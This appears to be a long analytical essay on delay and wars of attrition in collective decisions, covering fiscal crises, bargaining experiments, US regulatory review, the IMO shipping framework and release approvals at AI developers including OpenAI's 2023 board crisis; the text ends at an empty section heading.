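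In most political disputes, a party that gives in still suffers until the others do too. A small party that accepts a budget plan, for example, still lives with inflation until the last necessary party agrees, so it has less reason to give in early. Klemperer and Bulow find that in such contests, when a player gives in does not depend on how many players must do so or on what the others do. Adding a party whose concession is necessary therefore does not change when the other parties give in, but the government may have to wait longer for the last one. Unlike in the spatial model, a new party can cause delay even if it wants the same policy as an existing one, as long as it too hopes to avoid the cost.

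### Which governments stabilise, and when

If the theory is right, governments that are hard to block should end crises sooner. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) tested this with yearly data from 1960 to 2003 on a large sample of developed and developing countries. The study counted a year as a fiscal crisis if the deficit was at least 4.75 per cent of GDP, and as an inflation crisis if prices rose by at least 14.05 per cent, thresholds that mark the worst quarter of the observations. It then measured how much the deficit or inflation fell afterwards, adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in a given year.

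In countries without a directly elected president, the deficit fell by 1.5 percentage points of GDP more in the year after a crisis than after other years. In countries with one, this difference was 1.9 points larger. The table gives this and similar estimates, each based on 1,707 to 2,949 country-years, with approximate 95 per cent intervals.

| Feature of the political system | Extra fall in the deficit (points of GDP) | Extra fall in inflation (points) |
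|---|---|---|
| Directly elected president | 1.9 (1.2 to 2.6) | 7.9 (2.9 to 12.9) |
| Executive's party controls the legislature | 1.1 (0.4 to 1.8) | 5.0 (0.4 to 9.6) |
| One more step of constraint on the executive | −0.4 (−0.5 to −0.2) | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.6) |
| Proportional representation | −0.7 (−1.6 to 0.2) | 6.6 (−0.5 to 13.7) |

In the year after a fiscal crisis, the deficit fell by about 3.7 points where constraints on the executive, scored from 1 to 7, were weakest and by 1.4 points where they were strongest. Alesina and colleagues say the results for inflation confirm this pattern, but the inflation estimate could easily be due to chance.

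Countries with proportional representation reduced inflation by more after a crisis than other countries did, and the difference was clearer over two to four years than over one. Alesina and colleagues call this result puzzling, because proportional representation tends to produce coalitions, which should slow stabilisation. The result became weaker at the shorter horizons when they adjusted for income, trade and financial development. After three years, governments that controlled the legislature had reduced deficits by more than those that did not, whether or not there had been a crisis, but a crisis no longer made the difference larger.

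Elections should also matter, because a clear result can show the losing side that it will not win by waiting. For each additional year left in a government's term, the deficit fell by an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of GDP in the following year. This pattern could also arise because governments avoid unpopular taxes before an election. Inflation showed no such link with the electoral calendar.

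Support from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had no consistent effect on deficits. After inflation crises, countries in an IMF programme reduced inflation by 13 to 21 points more than countries without one over two to four years. Governments that ask for help may be more or less determined to reform than others, so the programmes may not have caused the difference.

Some improvement after a crisis would occur without any reform. An unusually high deficit often follows a bad year for tax revenue and falls when revenue recovers. Comparing types of government is more informative, though deficits that fluctuate more will also fall further after a peak. Alesina and colleagues found that the results did not depend on Latin American countries, many of which have presidents and a history of high inflation.

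These findings support the idea that governments act sooner when opponents cannot easily stop them. They are much weaker evidence that the opponents were fighting a war of attrition, since veto player theory makes the same prediction without assuming hidden costs or a contest of patience. Unlike veto player theory, the war of attrition model explains delay partly by how unequally a stabilisation divides the burden, which Alesina and colleagues did not measure.

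Another possible test is whether a country becomes more likely to stabilise as a crisis continues. Alesina and colleagues cite a study of high inflation by Hamman and Prati (2002), which found no such increase. They suggest that countries may have adapted to inflation by linking wages to prices. But the simplest version of Alesina and Drazen's model predicts that stabilisation becomes less likely each year, because the groups with the highest costs give in first. In the example above, the concession rate falls from 25 to 10 per cent a year.

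Ending crises quickly does not necessarily make a government better. Presidential systems had inflation crises in 37 per cent of the years studied, compared with 20 per cent for parliamentary systems. A government that can overrule its opponents can also make them bear most of the burden.

### Contests in the laboratory

Experiments can settle some questions that national statistics cannot, because the experimenter sets each player's costs and knows what the theory predicts. In *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp 2008), 282 people took part in two-player contests for a prize of 100 points. In most sessions, each player's cost was between 2.2 and 4.4 points a second. Players knew this range and their own cost, but not their opponent's.

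The theory predicts that a player whose cost is 4.4 will quit immediately, one at 3.3 will hold out for about 18 seconds, and one at 2.4 for about 81 seconds. In the experiment, players gave up sooner than predicted. This was surprising because people had spent too much in most earlier experiments with related contests. Hörisch and Kirchkamp also found overspending when both players, including the winner, had to pay their full bids, whereas in a war of attrition the winner stops paying when the loser quits.

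Hörisch and Kirchkamp had some players choose their quitting time in advance, while others watched a clock and their mounting costs and decided when to stop. The two procedures are equivalent in theory, but players quit early mainly when they watched the clock. Risk aversion could explain why people quit early, because holding out means accepting a growing loss for an uncertain prize, but it does not explain this difference. Seeing the losses grow may have led people to give up sooner than they would have planned.

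A larger experiment produced results closer to the theory's predictions. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013), in *War of Attrition*, ran 3,800 contests based on a model of firms in a market with too many competitors. The less efficient firms tended to be the ones that left, at close to the predicted times. Describing the stakes as losses instead of gains made little difference.

The experiments therefore give stronger support to the prediction about who gives in than to the prediction about when. They also simplify the decision in ways that probably matter. Each player decided alone, for small stakes, and in Hörisch and Kirchkamp's contests knew the exact range of the opponent's costs. A party leader has to guess how much delay hurts the other side, and she may lose her job if she concedes, even when conceding would be best for her party.

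### Not knowing who will gain

In *Resistance to Reform* (1991), Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik proposed a different explanation for delay. They argued that people may reject a reform that would benefit most of them because they cannot tell in advance whether they will be among the winners. In a war of attrition, by contrast, the parties know who will bear the cost of each plan and fight over which to adopt.

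Suppose 100 people vote on a reform that gives each winner one point and takes one point from each loser. Forty know that they will win. Of the other 60, 20 will win and 40 will lose, but nobody knows which. Each of these 60 has a one-in-three chance of winning and so expects to lose a third of a point. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If someone had imposed it, 60 people would have gained, and that majority would have voted to keep it.

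If voters adopt a reform because they expect to gain, and most of them turn out to lose, they can repeal it. But if they reject a reform, they never learn who would have gained from it, so uncertainty favours the status quo even when nobody is holding out for better terms.

A crisis can end either kind of delay. It makes waiting more harmful in a war of attrition, and in the voting example it makes the status quo worse, so uncertain voters become more willing to take a chance. We therefore can't tell which explanation is right from the fact that reforms often follow crises. A trial of the reform in one region might show which is right, because it could win over voters who did not know whether they would gain but would do little to settle a dispute between parties that already knew who would bear the burden.

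Sharing the gains would also help in both cases. The reform in the example produces a total gain of 20, so if the winners compensated the losers, everyone could be 0.2 better off. But the uncertain voters would have to trust the winners to keep their promise, the same problem Lindvall identified in bargains between governments and unions.

In the French case, uncertainty about who would gain probably explains little of the delay, because the parties knew whose voters would pay under each plan.

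## Running out the clock

In the fiscal crises and laboratory contests described so far, waiting hurt both sides. But a company that profits from an old law earns money every month a reform is delayed.

If a party loses nothing by waiting, even a tiny chance that the other side will surrender is worth waiting for. If it gains from the delay, it would wait even if it knew the other side would never surrender. A defender in either position never concedes, so the challenger cannot outlast it. The challenger can accept the fallback outcome, make the delay harm the defender, or find a way to act without the defender's consent.

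Employees strike to put pressure on an employer that is stalling, and legislators do the same to their opponents by refusing to fund one programme until they get a vote on another. The WTO members that set up a substitute appeal procedure bypassed the United States instead. Putting pressure on the stalling party usually hurts the challenger too. Strikers, for example, lose their wages.

### Why the stronger side seems to give in first

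As the example of the two departments showed, when both sides give in at random, the side that loses more by waiting is more likely to win, because the rate at which each side gives in depends on how much the other loses by waiting. This is hardest to believe when delay barely hurts the defender. If winning is worth 10 to each side, and each month of delay the challenger loses 2 and the defender loses 0.1, the challenger wins 95 per cent of these contests.

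Myatt calls this equilibrium "quirky" in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (2005). He notes that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson found it troubling in 1989 and suggested that the weaker player should concede immediately.

The game also has equilibria in which one side would fight forever and the other gives up at once. Either side can be the one that would fight forever, even the weaker one, because it never has to carry out the threat. Myatt removes these riskless threats by changing the rules slightly. In one version, each player has a small chance of being unable to quit. In another, the winner incurs losses for some of the time it had planned to fight, and in a third, chance decides the winner after a distant time limit. Planning to fight for a very long time now risks losses, so only a player who values the prize very highly would do it.

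Small differences between the players then matter a great deal. Suppose neither side knows how many months of fighting the prize is worth to the other, but both know that the average is 12 for defenders and 10 for challengers. If the values follow an exponential distribution, the defender is 2.7 times as likely as the challenger to find the prize worth more than 60 months of fighting, and about 150 times as likely to find it worth more than 300. The defender's threat to hold out that long is therefore far more credible. As Myatt's changes to the rules become negligible, the side that looks weaker almost always gives up at the start, even if it values the prize more.

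In this model, a player's perceived strength matters more than her actual strength. Myatt (2025) adds in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make her stronger, since others cannot rule out that she values the prize very highly. Li found that looking eager was a disadvantage, but in those contests everyone benefited once somebody paid. A challenger may face both effects, doing better if others think it is determined to win and worse if they think it can't bear the delay.

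Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, reach a similar conclusion by assuming that a few bargainers are obstinate and will never accept less than they first demanded. Flexible bargainers can pretend to be obstinate. Suppose the defender and the challenger are dividing 100 and each demands 60, so whoever gives in gets 40. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate. A month's delay reduces the value of a settlement by 2 per cent for the defender and 8 per cent for the challenger.

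The defender's concession rate must again keep the challenger willing to wait. By not giving in now, the challenger loses 8 per cent of 40 each month, and if the defender gives in, the challenger gets 20 more. The defender's rate is therefore

0.08 × 40 ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.16, or 16 per cent a month

The same calculation gives the challenger a rate of 4 per cent, so the defender, the patient side, still gives in faster. Because a flexible defender would give in so quickly, one that holds out soon looks obstinate, and after about 19 months the challenger would be certain that it is. The challenger would need about 75 months to convince the defender of its own obstinacy, because it gives in more slowly.

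This gap cannot last in equilibrium. A flexible challenger would surrender as soon as it was certain that the defender was obstinate, and a flexible defender that foresaw this would stop giving in shortly beforehand. Both sides must therefore become certain of the other's obstinacy at the same moment. This requires the challenger to give in on the first day with 89 per cent probability. If it does not give in that day, the chance that it is obstinate rises from 5 to 47 per cent. The defender's high concession rate applies only to the few contests that continue after the first day.

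The defender's advantage depends on how much the defender demands. In the table, the challenger always demands 60, and the last column gives a flexible defender's expected payoff, valued as of the first day.

| Defender demands | Defender's concession rate | Challenger's concession rate | Chance that the challenger gives in at once | Value to the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% a month | 4% a month | 89% | 58 |
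| 80 | 4% a month | 2% a month | 78% | 71 |
| 90 | 1.6% a month | 1.6% a month | 0% | 40 |

A defender that demands 90 loses the benefit of its patience, because the challenger would get only 10 for giving in and so loses little by delaying. Abreu and Gul show that if obstinate bargainers are very rare and the parties can choose among many demands, the parties settle almost at once, in shares inversely proportional to their impatience. In this example, the defender would get 80.

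In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) tested this theory in the laboratory. Participants imitated the obstinate bargainers whom the experimenters had introduced, as the theory predicts.

If the weaker side should give up at once, something else must explain why lopsided disputes can last for years. In Gieczewski's *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (2023), the costs of fighting change unpredictably, and both sides can see the changes. Each side gives up only when conditions become bad enough for it, and under intermediate conditions both fight on. A challenger might therefore persist against a stronger defender because an election or a scandal could raise the defender's costs of delay. Myatt's results also allow for some fighting if his changes to the rules are more than tiny. The weaker side then gives up quickly but not instantly, and sides that look almost equal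 fight.

### A six-month illustration

A defender needs less patience if the decision will soon be pointless. In an invented example, a decision becomes pointless in six months, and the challenger loses 2 units for each month of delay. The challenger can force an immediate decision in its favour at any time, but loses 9 units by doing so.

The challenger loses 12 if it does nothing for the six months and 9 if it forces the decision, so forcing is worthwhile on the first day. After a month and a half, the remaining delay would also lose it 9, so it gains nothing by forcing the decision. After that, it does better to accept the delay.

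Now suppose the defender promises a review that will last a month and a half and may lead to a settlement. If the challenger waits for it, it loses 3. If the review comes to nothing, it loses another 9, whether it then forces the decision or lets the time run out. With a probability *p* that the defender will settle, the expected cost of waiting is

3 + 9 × (1 − p) = 12 − 9p

This is less than 9 if *p* is above one third. A challenger that sees a 40 per cent chance of a settlement will therefore wait, at an expected cost of 8.4. Its choice is reasonable, but if no settlement comes, it will have lost its credible threat. The promise helps the defender even if the defender never meant to settle.

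Short reviews need less trust than long ones.

| Length of the review | Chance of a settlement that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Half a month | 11% |
| 1 month | 22% |
| 1.5 months | 33% |
| 3 months | 50% |
| 4.5 months | 100% |

Even a defender whom nobody trusts much can ask for three half-month delays, one after another. Each time, the challenger needs only an 11 per cent chance of a settlement to agree, but after the third delay it no longer has a threat. The challenger can protect itself by trusting each new promise less than the last, or by setting a date in advance on which it will act whatever the defender says.

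The challenger has even less time to act if forcing the decision might fail. With an 80 per cent chance of success, forcing saves 9.6 on average on the first day and stops being worthwhile after about eleven days. A lawyer who persuades the challenger that its case is slightly doubtful gains the defender about five weeks.

This advantage would disappear if the disputed activity had to stop until the review ended. Delay would no longer hurt the challenger, and the defender would have a reason to finish the review quickly.

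### Ways to use up time

Requests for further study and referrals to another committee take little effort, and they are awkward to oppose because they sound responsible. They can also keep a proposal pending without anyone having to reject it. At the Antarctic meetings that van Elteren and Kleshnina studied, members deferred new proposals or referred them elsewhere far more often than they recorded a failure to agree.

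The United States keeps unusually good records of slow reviews. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews significant federal rules before agencies issue them. According to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013), an executive order gives OIRA 90 days, with one possible 30-day extension. *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (Copeland, 2013) examines how long reviews actually took. Copeland wrote it for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that studies how to improve government.

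Reviews took about 50 days on average from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. The number that took more than 90 days rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*. Copeland also interviewed senior officials from eleven agencies and departments, who spoke anonymously. Several linked the delays to concern about issuing costly or controversial rules before the November 2012 election. Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013) reported this suggested political motive.

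The averages would be weak evidence without the interviews. The longest average comes from the months after the election, when the supposed reason for waiting was gone. That could still fit the political explanation, because a review enters the average only when it ends, so a rule that OIRA held throughout 2012 raises the 2013 average. But OIRA was also between permanent heads. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* notes that the Senate confirmed a new administrator in June 2013, and that review times depend partly on how complex and novel a rule is.

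An average can also hide a delay that affects only a few rules. If an office reviews 80 rules in 50 days each and holds 20 controversial ones for 300 days, the average is 100 days, although most reviews are no slower than before. The official figures exclude any informal review before the 90-day clock begins. Copeland's interviews suggested that OIRA was increasingly reviewing drafts this way, often for many months or even years.

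The delay also harmed people outside the process. ACUS (2013) cited a food safety expert at the Pew Charitable Trusts, who complained in September 2013 that the government still hadn't issued several rules required by a January 2011 law. She argued that the delay was needlessly putting people at risk.

Agencies also use delay for their own ends. In her 2017 article *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pacing of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter found that US agencies tend to finish rules quickly when the political climate is favourable and slowly when it is not. In an unfavourable climate, an agency delays a change it wants because hostile politicians or judges might overturn a rule that it finishes now.

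Delay can influence decisions even when the people causing it cannot block anything. In *Limited Obstruction* (2018), Christian Fong and Keith Krehbiel analysed a legislative minority that can slow the majority down but must eventually let it vote. The minority has influence because time is short. Suppose a majority has 300 hours of debating time and wants to pass 40 measures. If opponents can stretch the debate on each to 30 hours, only ten will pass, and the majority has to choose its priorities. It may also accept amendments in return for shorter debates.

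In 2013, the US Senate began letting a simple majority end debate on most nominations. A minority could no longer block these nominees on its own, but it could still use up hours of debate on each one.

A person with a veto can cause delay by refusing an offer that she prefers to the status quo. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies a proposer who can make a new offer after each refusal. Suppose a company has no rule on safety testing, a proposer wants to require 10 weeks, and the person with the veto would like either 4 weeks or 7. If she wants 4, she will accept anything below 8. If she wants 7, she would rather have 10 weeks than none, but she may refuse 10 in the hope of a lower offer, such as 8, that she likes better. The proposer can't tell whether she is bluffing or really wants 4.

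The proposer can respond by first offering slightly less than 4 weeks. Someone who wants 4 accepts. Someone who wants 7 refuses, because she expects an offer of 10 next and likes 10 about as much as 4. The proposer learns from her refusal that she would accept 10, so he can insist on it. If both are patient and he thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that she wants 7, this approach is better for him than offering 8 at the start. Ali and colleagues find that the game can also have equilibria in which the proposer soon has to compromise, so his success depends partly on what each expects of the other.

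### How the shipping vote slipped past 2026

Opponents of the Net-Zero Framework for shipping were able to postpone it without defeating it when the vote was adjourned in October 2025. The framework combines a standard for ships' fuel with a price on their greenhouse gas emissions. Member governments of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, had approved it in April 2025. When they adjourned the session due to adopt it, they agreed to keep working towards consensus (IMO, 2025).

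Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some of the 57 countries that voted to adjourn had supported the framework in April, and that 21 abstained. Adoption needed two thirds of the votes, or 71 of the 106 cast, but adjournment needed only a simple majority and allowed governments to avoid the framework without openly reversing their earlier vote. Some delegates told Argus that adjourning was in effect a vote against adoption. Others blamed "outside pressures" more than concerns about the text.

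The framework's supporters also had reasons to fear a vote, while an adjournment at least kept the proposal alive. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, it became clear that supporters might not win by a large enough margin. Governments with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could also have overturned a victory by objecting in writing afterwards.

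The delay lasted much longer than a year. The rules were originally due to start in 2027, but after the adjournment, DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025) gave 1 March 2028 as the earliest start date. At its regular session in spring 2026, the committee set up a working group and let governments propose changes to the text they had already approved. MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December, but only if the committee still wanted it to.

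In September, negotiators put off several more questions, including how to count emissions over a fuel's whole life cycle. Observers quoted in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) thought at least two thirds of governments supported a central system for charging for emissions. But another round of talks in November ended without an agreed text. By then, several delegations were arguing that the relevant part of the pollution convention could not cover compulsory payments.

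On 30 November the IMO gave the day set aside for the vote to the regular committee, which pushed any adoption into 2027, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, reported on 3 December that governments were about to reopen the fuel targets and move the expected start to 2029, though the committee still had to approve its report the next day. The IMO aims under its strategy to cut annual shipping emissions by at least 20 per cent from 2008 levels by 2030, and rules that begin in 2029 could do little to achieve that.

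While governments talked, conflicts disrupted oil supplies and made energy security a higher priority. "The situation is not the same as it was 18 months ago", the IMO's secretary-general said, according to Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* (2026). The delay also gave more time to shipowners who had invested heavily in vessels that run on liquefied natural gas, some of whom opposed the framework.

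It is hard to judge how much of this was stalling. The campaign group T&E accused the United States of delay tactics, and every postponement helped the governments that opposed the framework outright. But the talks also produced serious proposals, including a Chinese plan with reward payments that reportedly received broad support in September.

Delay may eventually work against the opponents. Before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global system, and the industry has warned repeatedly that regions and countries will otherwise write their own rules. Such rules would let the framework's supporters bypass the veto, at least for ships that use their ports. Some shipowners who dislike a global charge might still prefer it to a patchwork of local ones.

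### Deadlines and penalties

Negotiators often settle at the last minute. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reported four experiments in which pairs of people had limited time to agree on how to share a prize. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. When the experimenters changed the conditions, the terms of the agreements shifted much more than their timing.

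People in this position lose little by waiting until just before the deadline, while an early concession may give up a point the other side was about to concede. Late agreement is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. Waiting is still risky, because two people who both mean to settle can miss the deadline.

A deadline has this effect only if missing it would hurt both sides. In Myatt's version with a time limit, chance decides the winner if both players are still fighting at the end. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to a player and she loses 1 for each month of fighting. An even chance of winning is worth 5, so once fewer than five months remain, she will hold on to the end. If missing the deadline gives the defender what it wanted anyway, it only has to hold out until then.

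In August 2011, the US Congress tried to create a fallback that both parties would dislike. The Budget Control Act gave a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats until 23 November to propose at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress did not enact such a plan, automatic cuts called the sequester would begin in January 2013. Half would come from defence, which many Republicans wanted to protect, and half from other programmes, many of which Democrats valued.

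The committee announced its failure two days before the deadline. Congress later postponed the cuts by two months, and they took effect on 1 March 2013.

The penalty was probably weaker than it looked. When the committee had to decide, the penalty was more than thirteen months away and a presidential election would come first, so each party could hope to negotiate from a stronger position later. Congress could also repeal what it had enacted. If a party thinks a penalty of 10 has a 60 per cent chance of repeal, it expects to lose only 4, so it will refuse a compromise in which it would lose 5. Some legislators also preferred the automatic cuts to the tax increases or benefit cuts that a deal would have required.

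Once the cuts began, they became the status quo, and those who wanted to reverse them needed the other party's consent. A penalty meant to force a decision can thus become a policy that is hard to change, though the two parties did agree in December 2013 to ease the cuts for two years.

### When waiting is worth it

Someone who asks for more time may simply want to know more. Suppose an irreversible project has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 10. Going ahead now is worth nothing on average. If a month-long study would show which result to expect, and the group loses 1 by waiting for it, waiting is worth 4 on average, because the group can drop the project if the study predicts a loss. If the group loses 6 by waiting, waiting is worth −1, and the group should decide without the study.

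Groups don't always use the option to wait well. In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (2012), Matthias Messner and Mattias Polborn analysed voters who learn more over time about whether they want an irreversible project. The best rule in their model requires more than a simple majority. But a stricter rule can make individual voters readier to approve the project at once, perhaps because a supporter who waits can't be sure that enough others will agree later. They also found that a society can be better off without the option to postpone, which is never true of a person facing the same decision alone.

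People also learn nothing by waiting if they can learn about a reform only by trying it. Bruno Strulovici's *Learning While Voting* (2010) examines this problem when each voter discovers only through experience whether a reform helps or harms her. She may support the reform less than if she were deciding alone, because a majority could later keep it when it harms her or abandon it when it helps her. Groups therefore experiment too little. A party that blocks a trial while it waits for evidence may be preventing anyone from collecting it.

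One way to tell whether a party wants information or is stalling is to ask what result would change its mind. A study has no value to a decision maker who will refuse whatever it finds. A sincere party should be able to say in advance which findings would lead it to agree, and to name a date and the people who will do the work. If the study produces those findings and the party then asks for another study, it is more likely to be stalling.

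Another test is to attach a condition to the extra time. In the six-month illustration, the challenger could agree to a review if the disputed activity stopped until the review ended. A party that wants only the delay has little reason to accept. But a party that sincerely wants information might also refuse if stopping is expensive or hard to reverse, so the reasons for a refusal matter.

It is rarely clear from a single delay why a rule was held up, but many delays can show a pattern. If White House reviews take longer because rules are complicated, complicated rules should take longer in every year. If politics is the cause, controversial rules should slow down before elections while routine ones keep their usual pace. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare review times for similar rules at different points in the electoral calendar, including the time drafts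 spend in informal review.

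## Boards and internal approvals at AI developers

A safety committee's request for more test results delays a release, whether the committee has a real doubt or is stalling. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said its questions and requests for data had held up a model on many other occasions without a formal request. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter recalled no pushback from the company.

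The committee's powers have grown in stages. The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) said that executives would decide whether to release a model and the board could reverse their decisions. OpenAI (2025) reported that an internal advisory group made recommendations to the company's leaders, and that the board committee, formed in May 2024, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

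In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to object. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can also require precautions, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

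Fortune (2025) counted four members on the committee. A two–two split would block a release if the committee had to approve it, but allow it if the committee had to vote to halt it. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell which rule would apply in a particular dispute.

### Who has to agree

It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a training run, which management can do at any time. The conditions give the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops models, but the only thing they explicitly let it halt is a release. Its approval right might also cover training, depending on what counts as "safety and security", but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never said publicly how it interprets those words.

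OpenAI once shared the approval of its new models with Microsoft, a major investor. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the two companies had set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Models that reached agreed levels of capability went to this board before their first release, as GPT-4 did. Microsoft then separately reviewed its own products that used the model.

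That separate review continues in some form. Microsoft says in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that it reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI cloud service. A refusal at this stage could keep a model off Microsoft's service but would not prevent OpenAI from offering it elsewhere. It is unclear whether the joint board still reviews models.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an outside check called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust chooses directors but does not approve releases. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to release a model, and informed the board and the Trust before going ahead. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

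| Developer | Who must agree to a release | Who can stop a release or a training run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Management and the safety committee | Management can stop either; the committee can halt a release, but its power over training is unclear |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI models on its own services | Microsoft's reviewers | Microsoft can withhold the model from its services only |
| Anthropic, under its 2024 policy | The chief executive and the safety officer | Management, or a board that overrules it; the Trust only through the directors it chooses |

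The Trust can influence what future boards want, which may matter a great deal over several years, but it is poorly suited to blocking a release planned for next week. Even if the Trust could replace a director immediately, the new director would need time to understand the issue and would still have to persuade colleagues.

At all three companies, management can refuse a release without anyone else's agreement. An outside body can refuse one only if it has a specific right to do so, and that right does not necessarily cover the months of training and testing before the release.

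### Getting round an approval

The joint board's experience with GPT-4 shows how a veto can fail without anyone overruling it. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Windows Central reports that Microsoft tested the unreleased model in India without the joint board's approval. An independent director of OpenAI heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that chief executive Sam Altman had attended.

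Altman also told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives this account, based on reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*.

A third allegation comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who now owns a competitor. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. An expert witness, assuming the lawyer's account was true, said that no board could accept such conduct. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman in May 2026 and that Musk said he would appeal. We cannot infer from the verdict what the jurors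 thought of this allegation.

In Pressman and Wildavsky's chain of clearances, a sponsor must obtain every approval. But in India someone went ahead without asking, and Musk's allegation was about whether the model needed a review at all. A company can avoid a veto over "major" releases by classifying a release as minor. Unless the approving body can monitor the company, it relies on the people it is meant to restrain to submit the releases that need approval.

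An AI developer's parent board can punish executives after they have acted. The strongest punishment available to OpenAI's directors was to dismiss the chief executive, which they did on 17 November 2023.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board needed nobody else's consent to remove Altman, and its decision took effect at once. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and the company's chief scientist, testified in 2026 that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the removal. Altman returned within five days, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

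The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. The Pragmatic Engineer describes the confusion that followed on Saturday and the anger within Microsoft, which had not expected the dismissal. The board could have offered examples such as the GPT-4 approvals. Without examples, employees had to choose between an unexplained decision and a chief executive many of them trusted.

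By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman a job and said it would take his colleagues too. Most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote, but together they could in practice veto any outcome in which OpenAI carried on without Altman. The employees' threat would have been much weaker without Microsoft's offer, which itself would have mattered less if few of them had wanted to leave.

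Legally, the board was defending the status quo, because Altman had been removed and would stay out unless the directors changed their minds. But their authority was useful only if OpenAI still had people to build and study its models, and each day without a settlement made those people more likely to leave. Under the company's rules, failure to settle meant a new chief executive, but in practice it would probably have left OpenAI without staff.

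Delay hurt Altman and his allies less than it hurt OpenAI's board. Employees faced an uncertain future and the possible loss of a planned share sale, but Microsoft's offer to hire them limited their potential losses. Microsoft risked disruption to products that relied on OpenAI's models, although it might have gained much of the staff if OpenAI collapsed. Altman lost little by waiting, because his support was growing.

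Some invented values show how this could lead the board to give in. Suppose the directors valued a working company without Altman at 10, a deserted company at 0, and a settlement that brought him back at 4. If *p* is the chance that the employees would carry out their threat, holding out was worth

10 × (1 − p)

This is greater than 4 only if *p* is below 60 per cent. The letter and the job offer made it hard to believe that the chance was so low.

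A board that cared only about safety might have been harder to move. If it valued a deserted company at 3, because a dangerous project would have ended, it would have held out as long as *p* was below 86 per cent. The employees' letter accused the directors of telling executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. If so, the threat might have frightened the directors less than the employees hoped, though Microsoft could have continued the same work with the same people.

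This outcome fits Myatt's theory that the side that looks weaker gives up quickly, but it could also reflect a change of mind. Sutskever was one of the four directors who had removed Altman, and he later signed the employees' letter. He may have decided that the dismissal was a mistake, or he may have still thought it right but not worth the company's collapse. A model of bargaining between two fixed sides cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities.

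The board gave in, but it won some concessions. Altman returned without a board seat at first and agreed to an internal investigation. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left the board, but Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, stayed. The Decoder later listed him as a member of the safety committee. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, Toner and McCauley concluded from their experience that self-governance "will not suffice" and that AI companies need outside regulation.

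### The stops of 2026

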